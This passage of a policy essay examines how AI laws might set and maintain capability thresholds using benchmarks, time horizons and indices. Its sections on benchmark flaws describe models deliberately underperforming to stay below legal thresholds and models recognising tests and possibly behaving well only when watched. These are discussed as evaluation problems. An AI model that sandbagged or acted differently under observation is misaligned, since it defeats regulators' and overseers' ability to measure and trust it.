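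Companies' own records show shorter horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, but METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares 80% horizons and finds about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure.

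Naam finds that this gap is growing, so a fixed line of 24 hours on the test would correspond to less and less real ability. A constant gap would matter less, because a legislature could set a higher line to allow for it. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because Naam treats the companies' task lengths as comparable with METR's, although different people estimated them for different work.

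### How Epoch's index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human times. Epoch AI relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the index, AI models take the place of the students and whole benchmarks the place of the questions. Ho and colleagues, who used the same method for their estimates of algorithmic progress, write the expected score s of a model on a benchmark as

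s = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI can add a new benchmark to its scale using models that have taken both it and an older one, which testing specialists call linking. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and α is 1 for both benchmarks. Model X scores 88% on the old one, so its ability is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. It scores only 27% on the new one, which puts its ability about 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark's difficulty is about 3. Model Y has taken only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its ability about 1 above the difficulty, at 4. Both models are now on the same scale, although the new benchmark is the only one they have both taken.

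Later data can change this result. If more models take both benchmarks and their scores suggest that the new one has a difficulty of 2.6, Y's estimated ability falls from 4 to 3.6. Y would then drop below a legal threshold of 3.8, even though nobody has changed or retested it. Re-estimation makes the index more accurate but a model's legal status less certain. A regulator could classify each model once, using the estimates available at its release. That would keep classifications stable, but two equally able models might have different duties because testers assessed them a year apart.

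The numbers also need a fixed reference, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the other models relative to them.

Linking works only while testers can still run the older models. METR could retest just 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. A law that relies on a linked scale should probably require developers to keep a few retired models available to official testers.

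An index can also serve as a threshold for the speed of progress. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how close the company was to that point. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

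The threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The scores also can't show what caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that estimate from the public report. A threshold for speed also requires that a point represent the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. This is hard to verify when only the newest benchmarks still separate the best models.

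### The composite proposed for the AI Act

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, designed their composite to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", the legal test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act. The proposal, one of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, starts from a table of models' scores on several benchmarks and applies principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that differs most between models. Because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, this first combination serves as a measure of general ability. In its simplest form, the composite is

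S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a benchmark score and each w its weight. A model has high-impact capabilities if S reaches a cutoff based on a reference model. The regulator chooses that model on legal and policy grounds, so officials remain responsible for deciding how capable is too capable. If they keep the same reference model, the line stays at a fixed level of ability. Choosing a newer one moves the line up with the frontier, as the AI Act's definition requires.

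The proposal gives four benchmarks as examples: MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). None of them can now separate leading models well. HumanEval and MATH Level 5 were close to saturation before the proposal appeared. By the end of 2025, the best models also scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond and about 90% on MMLU-Pro, where faulty questions leave little room for improvement.

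Suppose the four benchmarks have equal weight and a reference model averages 79. The next year's best model averages 92.5 and its successor 95. The successor may be a much larger advance than a 2.5-point gain suggests, but these benchmarks have no questions hard enough to show it. The weights may not reveal the problem either, because a saturated benchmark can keep a large weight if the sample includes older models, which it still separates from the new ones.

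Hobbhahn and colleagues expected the benchmarks to become outdated and recommended updating them every six months, with a group of experts overseeing the selection. That schedule would be difficult to keep if each update needed a delegated act, because the objection period can last up to six months. The Commission would do better to put the method in the act and leave the list of benchmarks to a faster procedure, if the AI Act allows it to delegate that choice.

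### Comparing the scales

| | METR's time horizon | Epoch's index | Composite for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Longest tasks with reliable human times | Hardest benchmark in the index | Hardest of the chosen benchmarks |
| After a change of tests | METR has to rerun old models | All scores can shift, including old ones | Regulator needs new weights and a new cutoff |
| Who can repeat the result | Few outsiders, since most tasks are private | Anyone with the scores | Anyone with the scores |
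| Abilities covered | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity | Whatever the benchmarks cover | Science, mathematics, general knowledge, short programs |

Epoch's index has the best chance of lasting, because Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark before the old ones saturate and doesn't have to measure how long people take to complete it. The index is still less precise near the top. With α at 1, raising a benchmark score from 99% to 99.5% increases the estimated ability by 0.7, while raising it from 50% to 50.5% adds only 0.02. A few faulty questions can therefore change a leading model's estimated ability substantially if no harder benchmark is available.

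Developers may make their models underperform on purpose to stay below a legal threshold, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose measures against this. The risk is greatest where developers run the tests themselves. The composite's four benchmarks are all public, so a developer would know which questions its model should miss. METR runs its own tests, mostly on private tasks, but a model trained to give up on long tasks would still get a short time horizon.

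General ability rises together with more specific skills. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. But a single model can depart from this pattern. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview reached the end of METR's scale while staying close to the existing trend on Epoch's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

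An average over many abilities is a fair measure for the AI Act, where the question is whether a model is among the most advanced. It suits the American laws on catastrophic risk less well, because a developer who trained a mid-sized model intensively on virology might hardly change its scores in mathematics or programming, and METR's tasks do not cover biology. Regulators could still use a general scale to decide which models get specialised tests for biological or cyber risks, provided they can also order those tests for a model with an ordinary score.

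## Benchmarks withdrawn or corrected, and tests that models recognise

Epoch's index and the composite proposed for the AI Act combine scores from existing benchmarks, so errors in those benchmarks affect both. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three benchmarks that AI companies had used to report progress.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model has not seen. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidate problems to produce the set.

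By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or to flaws in the problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description left out. For example, one problem's tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

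That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, three points above the best result. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because developers train on the public code that the problems come from. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, each of these three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

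OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. These passes make up at least 8% of the benchmark on the lower count of broken tasks and at least 14% on the higher. Some may be due to tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, but the engineers chose this as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. Lucky guesses and remembered answers may account for the other passes.

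OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that a model often failed, so it was better at finding correct fixes that the tests rejected than bad fixes that the tests accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the second kind of error. Four maintainers of the original projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Their review covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but those problems were about as hard for models as the rest.

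Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose problems can each take researchers hours or days. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

A law that compares models with one another, as the EU's definition does, could still work after such a correction, but a law that sets a fixed score might not. Suppose a law covers models that score at least 50%, and a model can solve 70% of the problems. If the grader marks every answer to the faulty 42% of problems as wrong, the model scores about 41% (0.58 × 70%) and the law does not cover it. After the correction, the same model scores 70% and is covered.

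### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both scores published on the same day.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (OpenAI calls this compaction). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

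| Model and reasoning effort | Games | ARC Prize's neutral harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its reasoning switched off in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain.

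Outside companies can also build harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 achieved that score with the company's SDK, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, and the result has not been independently confirmed. If it is correct, a model's developer does not control how capable the model becomes after release.

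A regulator concerned about misuse should use the higher score. The lower score reflects a limitation that anyone who buys or steals the model can remove by running it with the best software available. OpenAI already uses both settings in its own products.

Choosing a harness is harder when the aim is to identify the most advanced models, as it is under the AI Act. The standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, but these disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to rely on stored reasoning. I would give every model the same budget and let its developer supply a harness. I would also have official testers try their own, because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by supplying a poor one.

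Evaluations also need a rule for how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In practice, the gain from repeated attempts is probably smaller, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggest, but it could still determine whether a law covers the model.

Epoch AI's rules for running SWE-bench Verified are a good example of the detail required. They fix the prompt, the tools, the 484 problems that run reliably on its system, and a limit of 2 million tokens, not counting text reread from a cache. The model has no network access, so it can't look up the human solution. Epoch AI gives each change to the rules a date and a version number. When it upgraded the harness and raised the limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI retested key models.

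A budget in dollars would be easier to compare across companies. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* allows each model $300 per problem on 68 unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two. The budget has to be reviewed because $300 will buy more computation next year as prices fall.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions against their instructions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) explains that the training reduced this behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

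Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. A 2026 experiment on open-weight models found at most small effects on their answers.

There is clearer evidence that models can recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which was which. Four open-weight models ranked a test record as more likely to be a test than an ordinary record about 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading closed models also did well above chance. These results do not establish how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

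Developers usually measure whether a model recognises a test by counting how often its written reasoning mentions that it might be in one. They report the results in system cards, which they publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a possible test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. For Opus 4.8, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that one of Anthropic's measures indicated more awareness and another indicated less. Anthropic trusted the measure that indicated more.

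*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these counts give only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often identify them anyway. A regulator should therefore not treat a falling rate of such mentions as proof that the problem is shrinking.

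Test awareness undermines some results more than others. A model can't solve a hard problem just by knowing that it is being tested, so a high capability score remains good evidence of ability, provided the model did not cheat. A low score is weaker evidence, since the model may not have tried. Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence still, because a model might behave well only when it expects someone to check. Laws that exempt a model from duties after a reassuring safety test rely on this last kind of evidence, so they should also require monitoring of the model in use.

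*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A legal metric needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Without one, a developer could argue that its model has not crossed the threshold, even though the test did not establish whether it had.

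The choice of graders can also introduce error. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI models helping to evaluate Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An official test could use graders from another developer and have people check a sample of their scores.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right ability

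A benchmark with correct answers can still lack construct validity. SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure software engineering, but Epoch AI notes that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of its 500 tasks in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small bugs, but weak evidence that it can run a project.

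*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for such problems. Its 29 expert reviewers recorded how each benchmark defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and scored the answers. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity.

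One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. A regulator would face the same problem with a hacking test made of short puzzles that experts designed for competitions.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters especially for short benchmarks. If a model can solve 80% of problems like the 43 in FrontierMath's hardest tier, chance alone could put its score anywhere from about 68% to 92%, which is on either side of a legal threshold of 75%.

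Reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers publications only up to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

Safety tests are less developed than tests of general ability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, finds that cybersecurity tests are quite mature but tests of manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. It lists METR's time horizon as a loss-of-control benchmark, but a time horizon does not show whether a model would resist control, which needs a separate test.

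Vanschoren wants the EU to classify models by both capability and safety results. To save money, all models would first take a cheap test of general ability, with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that were stronger, raised concerns or were meant for high-risk uses would take the full safety tests. This plan conflicts with the study's own argument that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyber or nuclear attack. Adding a small set of biological, nuclear and cyber questions to the first stage would help catch such a model.

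### Maintaining an official metric

A regulator should adopt a procedure for maintaining a metric when it adopts the metric, before a company has an interest in how a particular error gets resolved. Testing organisations have already tried most of the steps, though usually after something went wrong.

| Step | Who has tried it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Epoch AI, for FrontierMath | Experts must write new problems; no public price |
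| Audits | OpenAI and Epoch AI | At least 828 expert reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro |
| Overlap between versions | Epoch AI and METR, for selected models | $17,000 to $50,000 for each Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Published error rates | OpenAI and Epoch AI, after audits | Little beyond the audit |
| Retirement criteria set in advance | No example in these cases | Little money, but less discretion |
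| Fallback test | OpenAI, informally, with SWE-bench Pro | Upkeep of a second test |

Private items slow contamination only if the companies under test can't see them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions and can read all but 50 of them, with their solutions. A regulator could not accept this arrangement for a legal test, so public money would have to replace the developer's. The regulator can still publish a few sample questions, as Epoch AI does. It need not follow Executive Order 14409, which classifies the whole test.

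An audit should sample passes as well as failures. AI models can make it cheaper. OpenAI's automated filter reduced the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to 286, and five engineers then reviewed each of those. If each engineer's review of a task took an hour and cost $100, the reviews would cost $143,000 in total. OpenAI has not published the actual cost.

Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months, the interval that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for capability tests. Six months would sometimes be too long. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's hardest tier in June, and by early September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it. A sudden jump or an unexplained plateau should therefore trigger an extra audit.

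When the test changes, the regulator needs to run some models on both versions. If the legal threshold is the score of a reference model, and that model gets 50% on the old version and 68% on the new one, the threshold moves to 68%. A correction can raise some models' scores more than others', so the regulator should run several models on both. At Astra's price of about $26,000 for a run at maximum effort in the standard harness, running ten models on one new version of ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $260,000, a small sum for a national regulator but a large one for a university group.

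Published error rates should count correct answers that the grader rejected separately from wrong answers that it accepted. The first error helps keep a dangerous model below a threshold, and the second puts a harmless one above it. The regulator should also correct individual scores publicly. Anthropic lowered a published web-research score for Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. A correction this small would rarely change a model's legal status, but a record of many corrections would show that a test is weak.

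Retirement criteria protect the regulator from pressure to keep a test that suits an influential company. A regulator could replace a test when any of these happens:

- an audit finds faults in more than 10% of the items
- the best models come within the margin of error of the highest possible score
- models do clearly better on public items than on equally hard private ones
- two reasonable harnesses put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold

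The 10% figure is a policy choice, but all three audited benchmarks would have been retired even at 15%. METR's shortage of long tasks would also have met the second condition. The fourth condition requires some judgement about what counts as reasonable, and the regulator could often solve that problem by changing the harness rules instead of the test.

A replacement benchmark needs an audit before anyone relies on it. OpenAI moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew its support for Pro about five months later. Repairs can also leave a gap between the announcement of errors and the release of a corrected version. Epoch AI announced on 11 May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the corrected version appeared a month later.

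During such a gap, models that the law already covers could stay covered. A new model could be covered provisionally if it matched one of them on a second, already audited test. This would sometimes cover a harmless model, so the provisional duties should be limited to notification, further testing and basic security. The regulator should have a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to retest the model on the repaired benchmark. If it misses the deadline, the provisional duties should end unless it publishes evidence for keeping them.

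## What the cases share and where they differ

A legal threshold, like a benchmark, needs rules for correcting it. The table compares those rules in eight legal and regulatory systems. In the last column, a "real change" means a new metric, a new number or a new rule about what to count.

| Case | What the statute fixes | Who may change the rest, and which way | Review due | Can a firm rebut? | Who supplies the data | Years between real changes |
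|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal test and an initial 10^25 | Commission, up or down | "When necessary" | Yes | Providers | None since 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 and $500 million | Nobody; a department advises the legislature | Every year | No | Developers | None since 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 and dollar amounts | Under Secretary, up only | Every 2 years | No | Developers | Not in force |
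| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; the order limits the test to cyber skills | NSA director, up or down | No date | Not public | Government testers, with developers' models | Classified |
| Electricity sellers | "Just and reasonable" prices | FERC, up or down | No date for the screens | Yes | Sellers | 2, 3 and 12 |
| Merger notices | $50 million and an index | FTC, only as GNP moves | Every year | No | Merging companies, official statistics | 24 before 2000, 1 since 2005 |
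| Large banks | $250 billion | Federal Reserve, for banks above $100 billion | No deadline | No | Banks | 8, then none since 2019 |
| Computers and AI chips | Notice to Congress of some changes | Bureau of Industry and Security, up or down | No date | For some chips | Manufacturers | 15 for the computer metric, 1 for the chip metric |

In seven of the eight cases, the regulator relies at least partly on figures from the companies it supervises. Broader power to update metrics and thresholds would not help an agency that can't check those figures. The EU and FERC allow rebuttal because crossing their thresholds has expensive consequences. Merging companies have less need for rebuttal because they only have to file a notice and wait.

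### The case for a number in the statute

A statute is harder to pass than a regulation because opponents have more chances to stop it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that this extra effort gives a statutory definition democratic legitimacy and makes it stronger in court, because several arguments that can defeat an agency's definition do not work against a statute. Developers can also plan around a number that only the legislature can change, and no official can widen the law to cover everyone or narrow it to please one company.

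Setting a threshold in statute only partly protects it from capture. It keeps lobbyists from reopening the question every year, but companies can still lobby the legislators who choose the number. SB 53's sponsors, for example, raised its revenue threshold fivefold in response to opposition. Congress also raised its main bank threshold fivefold in 2018, far more than indexing would have done.

A fixed compute threshold also leaves some uncertainty about who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that training runs routinely fail and restart from a saved copy. A developer might complete a run of 8 × 10^25 operations but have to repeat another 3 × 10^25 because of crashes. Counting the repeated work would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above a 10^26 threshold, while excluding it would leave the developer below. It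 is also unclear what to count when a model keeps learning after release, because its training never clearly ends. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could interpret these cases differently.

The table also shows that when only a legislature can change a threshold, long gaps lead to large jumps, which release many companies from the rules at once. Congress left the merger threshold unchanged for 24 years and then more than tripled it. It left the bank threshold unchanged for eight years before raising it fivefold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* credits the state's yearly recommendations with "definitional adaptability", but the legislature has to adopt every change.

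### The case for fixing only purpose and procedure

Agencies can issue more detailed rules than a legislature and amend them more easily. They can also hire specialists, while legislators and their staff have to cover every subject. FERC, for example, dropped its market-share test when the electricity industry changed, then replaced the next test after sellers showed that it was flawed. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its chip metric in 13 months. Both agencies corrected what they measured, which they could not have done by adjusting the old threshold.

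But agencies with similar powers have also left them unused or acted slowly. The Commission has not used its power to change the 10^25 threshold in more than two years. American bank regulators have not changed their main thresholds since 2019, and even the Bureau took about three years to control rented computing power. Acting quickly also has drawbacks, as FERC's abrupt change of test in 2001 showed.

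A formula has been more reliable than discretion at keeping a number current. The FTC has adjusted its merger threshold every year since 2005 because the law requires it to. But adjusting the threshold could not show that deal size was the wrong measure for mergers between dialysis clinics, so someone with discretion had to look for that problem.

Eight cases are too few to prove a general rule, especially as the agencies differ in budget and political pressure. But they suggest that a legislature can write a formula that applies automatically and let the agency depart from it for published reasons. This would avoid both a fixed number and an agency free to ignore the subject.

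The legislature should still decide the law's purpose, because that choice affects the threshold more than any technical estimate. The largest training runs are growing 4.6-fold a year, and efficiency is improving threefold. After two years, a 10^26 threshold should therefore rise to about 2.1 × 10^27 if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, or fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 if it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 190, while changing the efficiency estimate from threefold to tenfold a year would lower the second by a factor of only 11. An agency that could choose between these purposes would be deciding whom the law covers, even if it called the change a technical update.

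*Legal Considerations* describes putting a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation. SB 1047 added a fallback. If California's agency had not issued its own compute figure by 1 January 2027, the original 10^26 would have stayed in force until it did. This avoids a gap in the law, but it also gives anyone who prefers the old figure a reason to delay the new one.

### Covering developers instead of models

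Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by applying the law to large developers. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often.

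Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to be covered. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

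A law about developers would not need to define a new model either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that companies already change their models almost weekly. Under the joint proposal, a developer might report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities found in any of its models, including those it uses only internally. Between these reports, it would report major decisions, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

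Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. That is a good answer for established companies, but it does not help with a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

Ball estimates algorithmic progress at about 400% a year and expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within 12 months. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years, a hundredth of the proposed trigger. Research budgets also include salaries and failed experiments, so costs may fall more slowly, but a spending threshold still misses more capable models each year.

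Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, regulating large developers will still be necessary but may not be enough. They admit they have no "very good answer" for risky models behind the frontier. Their trigger is therefore a sensible way to decide which companies need regular audits, but a poor way to find every dangerous model.

Combining the two kinds of trigger can help, depending on how a law joins them. The advocacy group ARI proposes covering developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million in the past year. Requiring both still leaves out the cheap model. A law that required only one of the two would catch more companies but also raise more false alarms.

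*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests regulating developers or "model families" (groups of closely related models). Regulating by family reduces duplicate paperwork when two models differ only by a little extra training, and the Commission already groups models built on the same pre-training run. But a regulator would still need a threshold to decide which families to cover.

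### A capability definition kept by an agency

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the law to stay focused on models but replace the proxy. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls on Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The agency would consult industry and set up a process for updating the definition regularly.

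She objects that two models with the same abilities can face different rules because one developer used more training compute. She also argues that a single federal definition could keep state and federal laws from diverging.

Such a definition would take effect too late for some duties, like protecting a model from theft during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious objection that developers would have a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result would bring them under the law. The public now depends heavily on companies to look for these dangers, so a law that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less about them.

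Official testing would reduce that incentive, but Congress would first have to give the agency more money, more skilled staff and access to the models.

Maldonado's proposal also leaves open whether to cover "today's technological frontier" or "tomorrow's greatest risks". She wants both, but a model can fall behind the frontier and still help someone make a weapon. The agency would have to decide how to treat such models before it could write a definition. Her idea works better as a second step after the compute filter that Heim and Koessler propose. Developers above the filter would have to take the tests whatever the result, and basic security could start before training.

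### Regular updates within limits

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The Institute for Law and AI published their comments, but they say the views are their own. They identify three obstacles to updating: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its original aim, and agencies may lack the knowledge to do the work.

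Their remedies are review dates known in advance, a named agency with enough staff and data, and limits on what it can change. A purpose clause could restrict updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to models that substantially increase a stated risk. It could also require the regulator to exclude models it is confident pose little danger. Arnold and Bernardo would allow quick changes between scheduled reviews when necessary.

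They also want exemptions, which are more precise than raising the threshold for everyone. The statute might release a developer from some duties if months of use showed that its model had not contributed to the relevant risk, or if people had stopped using the model. The exemption could be temporary or permanent, and automatic or dependent on a regulator's approval.

The final SB 1047 gave the agency power to set a new compute figure. Arnold and Bernardo overlook this when they say the bill left out updating except for inflation, so the bill was a better precedent than they suggest.

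Legislators have to limit how much an agency can change a threshold without knowing how fast the technology will improve. If an agency can at most halve a threshold each year, it can reduce 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the agency would need to reduce it to 2.8 × 10^24 over the same period to keep up. Such a limit lets companies plan when progress is slow, but it can also prevent the agency from lowering the threshold enough when progress is fast.

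The wording of the purpose clause also matters. Arnold and Bernardo's example refers to the most advanced models "or" the riskiest ones. An agency could cite the first half to justify raising the threshold and the second half to justify lowering it, so the clause would limit the agency much less than it appears to.

### Defining the frontier by recency

A definition can also come to cover different models without anyone updating it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of capability benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The *Frontier AI Auditing* definition also covers systems, so better software around an old model could bring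 it back into scope.

Suppose the best model scores 150 on an index and the best score rises by 15 points a year. The definition then covers models that score at least 135. If progress slows to 3 points a year, the minimum rises to 147. A model at 140 then falls outside the definition, although its abilities have not changed and it is closer to next year's best model than it would have been at the faster pace.

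Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in scope. Many systems could also end up in scope if competitors caught up with a leader that had stopped improving. Brundage and colleagues accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer, and that a specialised model can be dangerous despite poor general scores. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, though according to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

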